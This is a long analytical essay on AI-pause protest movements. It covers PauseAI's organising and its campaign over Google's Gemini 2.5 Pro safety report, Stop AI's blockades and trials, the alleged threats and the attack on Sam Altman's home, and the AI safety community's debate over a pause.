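Volunteers hand out leaflets and run stalls to find new members, though PauseAI expects most committed members to come through people they already know. PauseAI cites the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign in 1964 to register black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have organised before. PauseAI therefore wants each organiser to train the next ones. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans a new group's first event with local people, travels to their city to help hand out leaflets, and then brings the group into a monthly call. The national chapter tries to keep the group going if its leader moves away.

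Protests are meant to show politicians how many people support a cause, which is a problem when few people come. Photographs of the protests may have more effect, since a close-up of a placard doesn't show how many people attended. According to PauseAI, the Wall Street Journal, the Guardian and other newspapers have used pictures of its placards to illustrate articles about public concern over AI. Protesters can also ask companies questions they would rather not answer. In a press release for a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in February 2026, PauseAI (2026) demanded that the companies' chief executives publicly support a pause. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug and other groups, some of which are more concerned with AI's present harms.

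PauseAI's main tool for reaching legislators is Activoice, which lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Each chapter chooses its own targets. Twelve chapters took part in the first campaign, timed for the AI summit in India in February 2026, and PauseAI counted thousands of emails across fourteen countries. Before then, it had no way of knowing how many people took part in its campaigns.

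Campaigners face a trade-off between what Tilly calls numbers and commitment. Activoice makes it easier to show numbers, but an email that takes less than a minute shows little commitment, and PauseAI itself argues that representatives respond to voters who take time out of busy lives. Meetings are better evidence of commitment, but far fewer people can be persuaded to attend them. PauseAI's German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

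PauseAI France asked candidates in municipal elections to sign pledges on AI safety, and the national press covered the campaign. Town councils have almost no power over the training of advanced AI, so the pledges are probably most useful as publicity and as a record to cite if a signatory later reaches national office.

The French chapter also took part in a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which began with people's worries about employment and then introduced the risk of extinction. The campaign ran a public survey that Le Monde reported, held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities, and recruited six partner organisations. Many more people worry about their jobs than about superintelligence, but those who join over jobs may want retraining or compensation instead of a treaty. PauseAI considers being drawn away from its mission one of its main risks.

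### The federation

PauseAI tries to control that risk through its structure. Until late 2025, about twenty people shared the leadership, with different members attending each meeting, and much of the organisation's business happened on Discord. It has since appointed a small paid executive team and become a federation of national chapters.

A chapter accepts the federation's charter and a small set of common documents covering PauseAI's values, mission, public positions, messages and code of conduct. It can add to them but cannot contradict them. Every member signs the code of conduct. The chapter uses PauseAI's name under a licence that the international organisation can revoke, and it passes important press enquiries to the communications director. It decides almost everything else for itself.

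The licence lets PauseAI quickly distance itself from a chapter that starts breaking the law or campaigning for something else, but PauseAI may well lose the chapter's volunteers when it withdraws the name. In mid-2026 PauseAI was also still bringing the chapters' web domains and social media accounts under its control, so an expelled chapter might have kept some of its audience.

PauseAI teaches its methods at training conferences called PauseCon. The first, in London in June 2025, offered training in community building, social media and digital organising, along with talks by Meindertsma, Leahy, Miles and Krueger (PauseAI UK, *PauseCon London 2025*, 2025). About eighty people from fifteen countries attended the second, in Brussels in February 2026. Within weeks, some of them had founded a Belgian chapter and others had begun to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk. The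 London conference ended with a protest against Google DeepMind, part of PauseAI's best-documented campaign.

### The campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The campaign concerned a promise that Google had made at the Seoul summit. On 21 May 2024, Google and other companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a voluntary code for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The first commitment was to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". The eighth, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing the risks.

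On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics thought this broke Google's promises. A Google executive had already said that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model went into full production. But TIME pointed out that Google had by then offered the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users. On 16 April the company published a short document with a brief section on safety tests, and on 28 April it added 17 pages of detail. The expanded document mentioned outside testers but did not name them, and Google had not answered when Fortune asked whether the British government's AI Security Institute was among them.

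In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI accused the company of breaking the spirit of the first commitment, because its report came almost a month late and at first did not mention external testing. PauseAI also accused Google of explicitly breaking the eighth, because the company would not say whether governments had taken part.

On Monday 30 June, the day after the training in London ended, protesters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross. Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, quoted the organiser, Ella Hughes, who said the company needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention". One protester had flown in from Philadelphia. They made three demands:

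- Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timetable for releasing safety reports on all future models.
- For each model, it should name the government agencies and independent groups that test it, and say exactly when they do so.

None of the three demands is for a pause. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) described a moratorium as the ultimate goal, but argued that if companies could ignore their promises while the risks were fairly low, nobody could hold them to anything later. A small demand also has tactical advantages, since Google had already agreed to the principle and could not easily call the protesters extreme, and a politician could support them without endorsing a halt to AI development. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the Islington Tribune that the company was committed to safety and continued to develop its testing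 and reporting, but did not take up the three demands.

PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their members of parliament and asked them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The organisation gave TIME the story in advance and published the letter on 29 August with the names of 60 parliamentarians, including Lord Browne and the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) repeated the three demands and called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It also warned of human extinction, but did not ask for a pause.

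The published list has since grown to 63 names: 14 of the 650 members of the House of Commons, 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and 22 members of the House of Lords, including two bishops. Members of the Lords do not face elections, so PauseAI's theory about voters cannot explain why a third of the signatories joined. Although few MPs signed, volunteers with no special access found dozens of politicians from more than ten parties who were willing to criticise one of the world's largest companies by name.

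Google rejected the accusation, saying that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the government's AI Security Institute. It also gave TIME the information it had earlier withheld. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers and confirmed that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the public release. The delay was more embarrassing for Google than the secrecy alleged in the letter.

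Whether Google broke its word depends on how one reads the commitments. One commentator objected online that a promise to report publicly sets no deadline, and that Meta and xAI had done much worse. The commentator also thought public release was the wrong deadline to insist on, because most of the danger comes from what companies do with a model internally before then. Someone defending the campaign replied that the delay mattered mainly because it suggested Google had not done the thorough testing it had promised before release. The commentator then accepted that, on balance, Google had not fully complied. That seems right about the eighth commitment, which includes explaining how governments are involved, because Google refused to say whether they were. The case is weaker on the first commitment, because Google said it had run its own tests before release, and the words "as appropriate"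 let it decide how much outside testing to consider.

Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, noted that Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI had declined to publish one for GPT-4.1. Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK chose Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. He concluded that voluntary commitments were not working and that Britain needed "real regulation". Peter Kyle, then the technology minister, had said before the 2024 election that he would require companies to share their safety tests, but the government had since delayed its planned law.

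Google's practice changed somewhat with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. According to PauseAI, Google gave the AI Security Institute access before release. TechRound reported that Google's launch statement named the institute and the same three private testers. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers only to "third party evaluator(s)" when describing outside tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which is less clear than the letter had asked for. Google had largely met the demand for names, but not the demand for exact dates of testing.

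PauseAI says the earlier access followed its letter but does not claim to have caused it. Google had other reasons to improve, including criticism from journalists and researchers that began before PauseAI's campaign. It was also already working with the institute. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the two had tested Google DeepMind's most capable models together since November 2023. The campaign is more likely to have prompted the disclosure about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google made it to a journalist who was writing about the letter.

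### Lobbying in Washington

PauseAI US asks politicians for much more at the first meeting. In 2026 it held its own PauseCon in Washington, where volunteers attended a lobbying workshop, met congressional staff and protested in front of the Capitol. A MIRI employee who attended in a personal capacity published a detailed and admiring account. The volunteers were to start by asking each office to support a global treaty halting the development of frontier AI and to publicly acknowledge the risk of extinction. If the office would not go that far, they could ask it to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the previous September.

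PauseAI US starts with its full demand, a treaty, which a congressional office can turn down more easily than a British politician can refuse to say that Google should keep its promises. But an office that does agree has agreed to what PauseAI US wants, whereas the 60 parliamentarians who signed the British letter may have no intention of supporting a pause.

Felix De Simone, the group's organising director, arranged meetings for at least sixty people. The workshop taught them to answer the objection that China would pull ahead by saying that China does not want to lose control of AI either, that enemies had cooperated during the Cold War, and that inspectors could verify a treaty. Leahy, a guest speaker, said a staffer had asked him whether his side were the idiots who wanted China to win. He had replied that a unilateral pause would obviously be dumb and that the two countries had to negotiate.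 He advised volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" rather than "treaty", because a treaty needs the Senate's approval. The MIRI employee thought this was good advice for a policy expert but unnecessary for a voter, and noted that "treaty" is short enough to fit on a sign.

He found it hard to judge how well the meetings went, because being polite is part of a staffer's job. Those he met asked sensible questions, including how soon he expected superhuman AI. Republicans controlled the committees, so his own representatives, all Democrats, could do little about the group's requests for hearings. PauseAI US told volunteers to treat the meetings as a start and to follow up. One local organiser described persuading his representative's office by pestering it for weeks. Passers-by took little notice of the protest, but the MIRI employee thought it had strengthened the volunteers' sense of belonging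 to a movement.

Like PauseAI, the workshop taught people to speak politely and professionally and to obey the law strictly. But Elmore's talk recommended "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", and PauseAI US seems less worried than PauseAI about attracting people who simply dislike AI. An organiser who ran a petition stall said passers-by would ask whether it was for or against AI, and many signed at once when he said it was against. Another speaker described an "avalanche of outrage" about AI that nobody could fully control but campaigners might be able to direct. PauseAI's post, by contrast, lists being seen as Luddites as one way the movement could fail, and says an early warning sign would be supporters describing themselves as anti-technology.

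## Why did Stop AI choose to break the law, and what followed?

When Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter split from PauseAI, they still agreed with its leaders about the danger. Fortune mentions a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds up a sign that reads "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", a view both men shared. They disagreed with PauseAI about what this belief entitles people to do. Elmore wants "democratic change through democratic means". PauseAI counts property damage as violence, and it does not let volunteers trespass, barricade gates or chain themselves to doors, even peacefully.

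Reichstadter had already used such methods for other causes. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in 2022, and later spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. He left two teenage children behind in Miami when he went to the Bay Area to campaign against AI. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, moved there from Seattle. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* described Stop AI as mostly a small group of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. One of its lead organisers, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

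### The plan

In its written proposal, Stop AI aimed to draw 3.5 per cent of Americans, about 12 million people, into peaceful protest. The threshold comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on movements that tried to overthrow governments. To apply it to its own campaign, Stop AI called the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI, though it added that it would prefer friendly relations with officials. It intended civil disobedience to attract the millions of protesters. But it also claimed in the proposal that a small group could "very easily stop" the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres, which would make mass participation largely unnecessary.

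*Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), written by an organiser, argues more modestly that a blockade would be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention to the company's recklessness. It says that stopping AI would require many other communities to restrict the data, labour or hardware that companies depend on. Kirchner and Reichstadter planned to sit in front of OpenAI's gate until the police arrested them, and to return whenever they were released until a court kept them in custody.

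At trial they would plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. The organiser noted that climate activists had tried it with mixed results. If the defence worked, Stop AI hoped to be free to keep blocking doors.

The group's press release put the chance that AGI would cause human extinction above 99 per cent, on the grounds that nobody can prove it would stay safe forever. The organiser defended that figure with a long argument of their own, but disagreed with the suggestion that AGI might arrive within a year, which they thought made no sense to expect. A commenter warned that even among experts who worried about AI, only a fringe believed the 99 per cent figure, and that readers would dismiss the group as cranks. The organiser broadly agreed with the criticism of the text.

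In its proposal, Stop AI addressed doubts about when AGI would arrive. It argued that if five years passed without AGI, being wrong would have done no harm, but if AGI was a year or two away, there would be no second chance. The group concluded that people had to do "everything possible, short of violence", and that a criminal record would not matter if everyone was dead.

### Does fear of extinction justify breaking the law?

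Most people accept that you may break a window to get a child out of a burning house. Courts that allow a necessity defence generally ask whether the danger was real and close, whether the act could be expected to avert it, whether there was a lawful alternative, and whether the act did less harm than it prevented. Stop AI's case is strongest on the last test, because blocking a door does trivial harm compared with even a small chance of human extinction.

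It is much weaker on whether the act could help. OpenAI does not train its models at its headquarters, so blocking the entrance would not stop the training, and police can clear a doorway in an afternoon. The argument about dates doesn't solve this problem, because it is a reason to take any early action, including writing to a legislator.

Stop AI can reply that lawful alternatives are too slow if AGI is one or two years away. This is its most serious argument, and its strength depends almost entirely on that forecast. But if most Americans want regulators to prevent superintelligence, as the group says, ordinary politics looks more promising than it would for an unpopular cause. The organiser admitted, however, that answering a poll takes little commitment.

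The organiser's second basis for the defence was that OpenAI was already doing harm, for example by generating disinformation and deepfakes. Those harms are more certain than extinction, but they are smaller, and people can fight them through lawsuits and legislation.

Stop AI has a better case if its blockades are meant to address the public. Martin Luther King defended sit-ins because they forced a community to confront an issue it had refused to discuss, and he did not have to show that a sit-in would end segregation by itself. Someone who breaks a minor law openly, harms nobody and accepts the penalty needs only a reasonable belief that the danger is serious and neglected to be justified. That justification is weaker than the legal defense of necessity, and a court need not acquit anyone because of it.

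An English judge considered a similar claim from climate protesters in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Sentence R v Daniel Knorr and others* (2025). The judge told four defendants that pleading guilty would have supported their comparison of themselves to civil rights protesters, who broke the law and accepted the consequences. This seems too strict, since civil rights protesters often contested their charges too. But it exposes a tension in Stop AI's plan, because defendants who plead necessity ask the court to spare them the penalty that people who commit civil disobedience traditionally accept.

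### Where does the argument stop?

The argument that anything is better than extinction can justify far more than a sit-in. Stop AI, for example, proposed phasing out every neural network trained with more than 10¹² operations. An ordinary laptop can perform that many within seconds, so the limit would cover almost all neural networks. Stop AI acknowledged that doing this quickly might make infrastructure collapse, but said that collapse was better than extinction.

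Stop AI has always ruled out violence, and it promised to condemn anyone who used it. But in its proposal, the group justified this mainly by results. It said that violence would not work and that Chenoweth had found nonviolent movements about twice as effective as violent ones. A member who stopped believing that nonviolence worked would lose that reason to reject violence. Stop AI conceded that peaceful disobedience might fail, but thought it worth trying because the alternative was death.

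PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* rejects violence as contrary to the group's aims and, "more to the point", morally wrong. The moral objection is a firmer basis for ruling out violence because it holds whether or not peaceful methods succeed. The forecast about AI could also be wrong, and Stop AI's own organisers disagreed about it. If it is wrong, Kaufmyn has inconvenienced a company and spent some time in jail, but someone who injured another person because of it could not undo the injury.

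### Blockades and interruptions

Stop AI announced its sit-in at OpenAI's gate for 21 October 2024, and members blocked the company's doors several times between then and February 2025. The best-documented blockade was on 22 February at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn that the company should not exist if it was building something it admitted could kill everyone. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" and chained the front doors shut. He, Kaufmyn and others then sat down in front of them.

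It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can hardly have delayed any research. The police told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. Officers cut the chain and, according to Transformer, made three arrests. The protesters could have informed passers-by almost as well from the pavement, but if they wanted attention from further away, the arrests were essential, because the arrests led to the subpoena and the trial.

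Stop AI also confronted people who were themselves worried about AI. That same February, one of its protesters climbed onto the stage at the Effective Altruism Global conference and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. In April a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, who had himself called for a pause in 2023.

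These interruptions presumably reflect Stop AI's belief that "AI safety is an illusion". If no research can make AGI safe, people who do safety research may seem to be shielding the companies from criticism. Necessity cannot explain the interruptions, since nobody on either stage was training a model. Transformer identified Emile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism, as one of the group's best-known supporters. Torres had warned that people in the AI safety community might start talking about using force, and mostly blamed Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing for this risk.

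### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He had left Stop AI in August amid internal disputes, according to Morgan, so the strike was not strictly the group's action, although newspapers often treat it as such. He called on the company's managers and staff to stop their "reckless actions" immediately and repair the harm they had done. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), he specifically wanted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk and call for an end to the technology's development.

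A few days later, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher who has since organised marches, followed his example outside Google DeepMind in London. A third person also took part that month. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the protests, but neither company responded.

Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes because, he said later, his body was beginning to shut down. Amodei had not met any of his demands. A hunger strike shows more commitment than holding a placard and need not break any law. But it puts pressure on a company only if people would blame the company for the striker's suffering, and few people knew about this one, so Anthropic lost little by waiting. Reichstadter had also asked for a great deal, since a chief executive might agree to a meeting but would be unlikely to call for an end to his own business.

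### A subpoena on stage

Stop AI members Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn readily admitted blocking OpenAI's doors, but told KQED they were contesting the misdemeanour charges so that a trial would publicise their cause. Kaufmyn said they believed there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years", and asked what anyone else who believed that would do.

In November 2025, while Sam Altman was talking with the basketball coach Steve Kerr on a San Francisco stage, an investigator from the public defender's office walked on and served Altman with a subpoena to testify. Stop AI claimed credit for the stunt, which made national news. The group announced that "a jury of normal people" would consider the threat of extinction from AI for the first time. Altman's lawyers challenged the subpoena, and the court quashed it in December.

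Reichstadter went back to OpenAI's headquarters on 4 December, a day after announcing that he would, and police jailed him for allegedly violating an order to stay away. The trial, due to start the next day, was postponed to late January and then postponed again. He was still awaiting trial in February 2026. Kaufmyn became the first member of the group to face a jury in San Francisco.

### The verdict against Kaufmyn

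About 20 supporters, most dressed in red, gathered outside City Hall on the morning the case began. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to come. Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail. She guessed she would get about 30 days and said she was "willing to accept the consequences."

Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness for the defence, but the jury convicted her in June 2026. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) lists four offences: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety as a means to an end. Her statement exaggerates the danger of locking a door at a closed office, although a chained entrance could trap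 somebody inside during a fire.

Kaufmyn received a light sentence. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and fines that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, an order her lawyer planned to challenge. The lawyer said the judge had dismissed one charge, interfering with a business, over First Amendment issues. That leaves three convictions, although later news reports still listed four.

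Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans" and took it as a sign that the jurors did not understand the danger. She may be right, but IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reports only that they rejected her argument that the blockade was necessary. They could have believed everything Russell said about AI and still thought Kaufmyn should have moved to the pavement.

Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August 2026. In NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, David Krueger, the founder of Evitable, suggested that she could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". The comparison is generous. Parks was arrested for breaking the segregation rule she was protesting against, so the arrest itself showed people the injustice. Kaufmyn has no particular objection to the law against trespassing, and her arrest for breaking it does not show anybody that AI is dangerous. Russell,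 more carefully, said that she had stood up for her beliefs and was being punished. He criticised the companies for taking such risks for private gain, but agreeing with her about the danger did not commit him to her methods.

Kaufmyn's week in jail brought the group more press than her trial had. By then Stop AI was starting to demonstrate outside City Hall as well as at company offices, because Kaufmyn said legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over the city's supervisors, starting with their president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knew from her time at City College, though city supervisors have little power over frontier AI. PauseAI might also have advised her to lobby legislators in 2024.

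Meanwhile, other people have adopted civil disobedience. On 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, 13 students occupied OpenAI's office in Washington for two hours, according to Wilkins's *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026). In May, Reichstadter had climbed the same Washington bridge he climbed in 2022 and stayed for most of a week. According to Fox News' *Anti-war protester hauled down from 168-foot DC bridge after 6-day stunt* (2026), he was protesting against both the war with Iran and AI, and faced charges including unlawful entry when he came down.

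### The crisis over Kirchner

In the autumn of 2025, Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. The group had marched behind a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". Hall thought people who get too scared "just kind of shut down", and under him the group began to talk about more than extinction. Morgan writes that Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, stormed out of a planning meeting in November.

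In a statement reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI then accused Kirchner of assaulting a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. Fortune identified the member as Hall. The group also said that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence, and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. It expelled him and warned the police and the companies.

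On 21 November, callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. No attack took place. The same day, Kirchner missed a court hearing on the blockade charges, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He posted online that he no longer had anything to do with Stop AI, and then disappeared. The assault and the threats remain allegations. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. When Gazetteer SF asked about him before her trial, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and begged him to get in touch.

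His former colleagues reported him to the authorities, including the police who had been arresting them, so the group acted on its commitment to nonviolence. But if their account is accurate, one of its two founders had not kept to that commitment. Nothing in the record establishes why. If he thought the group was becoming too timid as extinction approached, though, he would have given little weight to the argument that nonviolence gets better results.

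In response, PauseAI US denied ever working with Stop AI, although Transformer noted that PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024. Both can be true if the protest came before the split. The denial mattered because a radical group can change how much support moderate groups in the same movement receive (the radical flank effect).

### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, somebody attacked Altman's house in San Francisco with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors and threatened to burn the building. In May, Fox News still described him as accused.

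He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, according to the group's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and given him a warning. Fortune quoted a message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that he had never held a role, joined a campaign or attended an event. It banned him after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual with a ban, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

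Several months before the attack, he had also visited Stop AI's online forum. The group says that he introduced himself, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he was told firmly that it would. Both groups condemned the violence and said he had never been a member. Elmore, who was travelling to Washington for her group's demonstration at the Capitol, said she had been "really smeared" by the connection.

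The denials are credible, because anyone can join a public chat server, but they leave open whether the groups' warnings influenced him. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Fortune that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He argued that ignoring people's concerns can also feed resentment, and gave the Luddites as an example.

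Weiss-Blatt's point applies to far more people than the protesters, including the heads of the leading AI companies, who signed the 2023 extinction statement. If the risk is real, people have to be able to say so. Campaigners have more control over how they describe their opponents. Calling a speaker a murderer, or saying that the companies have "put a gun to all of our heads", as Krueger did outside City Hall before Kaufmyn's trial, describes a situation in which most people think force is justified. Krueger used the image to call for nonviolent action, but a listener might conclude that violence is justified.

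PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements there would be more isolated, desperate people with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, likewise told Fortune that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". The argument is plausible, and nobody can count the attacks such groups have prevented. But if the allegations are true, the suspect had found two of these groups, and both had warned him about violence.

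## Why did established AI safety organisations and funders keep their distance?

Many people in established AI safety organisations had doubts about the protest groups long before the attack on Altman's home. Some thought a pause would do harm, or at least that it was the wrong time for one. Others liked the idea of a pause but thought PauseAI would campaign for it badly. People arguing on the forums often mixed up these two objections.

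Ordinary effective altruists seem to have been friendlier than the institutions. In 2024 PauseAI US narrowly missed winning money in the Effective Altruism Forum's donation election, in which readers vote on how to divide a fund. A forum member who checked the votes on Elmore's posts found that readers mostly approved of them, including comments that accused effective altruism of being too close to AI companies. Another member guessed that most effective altruists would oppose a pause but would also dislike the companies' racing and lobbying. Elmore thinks newcomers like the idea of a pause about as much as the general public does, and that the resistance comes from the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area.

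### Is it too early for a pause?

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a debate about pausing AI. Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, argued that a pause would probably backfire. She said safety researchers would lack more capable systems to test their ideas on, and development would move to countries with looser rules. She also expected chips to pile up, allowing companies to advance quickly once the pause ended, a problem known as hardware overhang. Elmore argued for taking AI safety to the public. She thought ordinary people were more receptive than the field assumed, and that outside pressure would make insiders' proposals easier to accept.

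Michael Dickens, an effective altruist who published a long review of AI policy charities in November 2024, answered versions of Belrose's objections. He argued that companies could do nearly as much safety research on systems three-quarters as good as the best ones, and that a pause would slow hardware progress by reducing demand for AI chips. He also cited a report by AI Impacts, Grace's organisation, which described overhangs in other industries and found none that behaved as people expect an AI overhang to. His point about chips is only partly convincing, because PauseAI would leave existing systems in use, and companies would still buy chips to run them.

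Carl Shulman, a researcher whose opinion other effective altruists often cite, did not sign the 2023 open letter because he thought a pause would be "much more impactful later on". He thought a voluntary pause in 2023 might use up the chance to pause when more was at stake. An early pause was far down the list of things he would ask politicians for, behind work on alignment and rules that let governments supervise the companies. He much preferred a binding agreement among all the great powers.

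Elmore replied that nobody can schedule a pause for the best moment, so people who ever want one have to start asking now. She also rejected the idea that society gets only one chance, arguing that more people will support a pause once they are used to hearing about it. She said Shulman later told her he had meant that unilateral pauses would be bad, and PauseAI does not ask for those as a lasting solution.

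The two positions are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. As another forum member pointed out, campaigners could ask now for a pause that starts when AI passes some agreed level. PauseAI's limits would apply immediately, so Shulman's objection counts against its proposal. But a treaty would take so long to negotiate that the pause might start about when he wants it to.

Dickens thought the strongest objection was that China, or a company that cares less about safety, would carry on, but he was 90 per cent sure it was wrong. He argued that treaties had worked fairly well for nuclear weapons, and that China was behind and seemed less interested in a race. He also thought it rarely matters who builds superintelligence first, because everyone dies if alignment is hard, and a fully aligned system would refuse to help its makers take over the world. It would matter if the system did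 whatever its makers told it. Dickens treated this as a narrow case, but it may not be, since many companies and governments would probably try to build an obedient system.

PauseAI notes that leading Chinese scientists have repeatedly signed statements about catastrophic risk and that a Communist Party plenum in 2024 called for systems to oversee AI safety. It also mentions a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres, which is harder to square with a wish to slow down.

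People also disagree about how much danger would justify a pause. In a forum thread that invited criticism of PauseAI, a member called Marcus said its case made sense only if the probability of extinction was extremely high. Someone asked him what risk of death he would accept for a chance of utopia, and whether he would say the same of Russian roulette. The comparison holds only if a pause would remove the danger. If a pause only cut the risk from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, its drawbacks would matter more, although 2 per cent of the world's population is still about 160 million people.

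### Does protest cost the field its credibility?

Marcus objected to PauseAI's behaviour as well as its aim. He accused it of "juvenile stunts" that made AI safety look less serious, and said its protesters called Altman and Amodei evil. When others asked for evidence, he produced a video in which people chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral each "sucks" and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis were reckless. He conceded that he might have misremembered the word "evil" but maintained he was "directionally correct". Another member searched for pictures of protests in general, found much harsher signs, and thought calling an executive reckless was fairly tame.

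Another critic said PauseAI was copying the climate movement without understanding why it worked. The critic argued that climate protesters can point to a scientific consensus but AI safety has nothing comparable, so passers-by who see a blockade outside an AI company will think the protesters are cranks. The point about consensus is fair, but PauseAI does not blockade offices, and the critic seems to have been thinking of Stop AI. Someone else blamed PauseAI for interrupting a talk and calling the speaker a murderer, then withdrew the claim on learning that Stop AI had done it. PauseAI was therefore losing some credibility over another group's protests, whose methods it rejected.

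Professionals in AI policy also worried that inexperienced campaigners would get in their way. One forum member compared the professionals to a trained football team that is scoring goals when a beginner joins in, and then has to spend its energy guarding against his mistakes. Someone replied that the professionals had no strikers and that many were colluding with the other side, and was told, "That's just completely false. Sorry I can't say more." A third person said that this secrecy was part of the problem. Policy professionals often rely on confidential conversations, so even when they succeed, they may be unable to prove it to people deciding whether to protest.

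### The February 2024 protest at OpenAI

Critics who worried about accuracy soon had a real example. Elmore had planned a general protest at OpenAI about six weeks in advance. Then news broke that the company had revised its usage policy, the rules for what people may do with its systems, and had taken a Pentagon contract. She made reversing the policy change the protest's "small ask", a topical demand that gives journalists a reason to cover the event. The "big ask" of her protests is always to pause AI.

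Elmore's press release said that OpenAI had changed its charter, the statement of the company's guiding principles, when it had changed only its usage policy. Breaking the charter would have been much more serious. The error spread to other materials, and Elmore repeated it aloud until she half believed it. When she noticed the mistake, she spent hours finding the copies, corrected the word and added a note about the earlier version. She told the protesters' group chat immediately, though people who had only seen a flyer may not have heard.

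Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, thought Elmore should have done more. That night he sent her a draft article that, by her account, accused her of deceptive practices and something like a bait and switch. He also called for "mechanisms" within effective altruism to prevent such unilateral actions. Elmore said she felt terrible about the mistake but had not meant to mislead anyone, and told him he was free to publish. She refused outside supervision because, she said, PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and did not want the community's approval, but said her first employee would check everything the group sent out.

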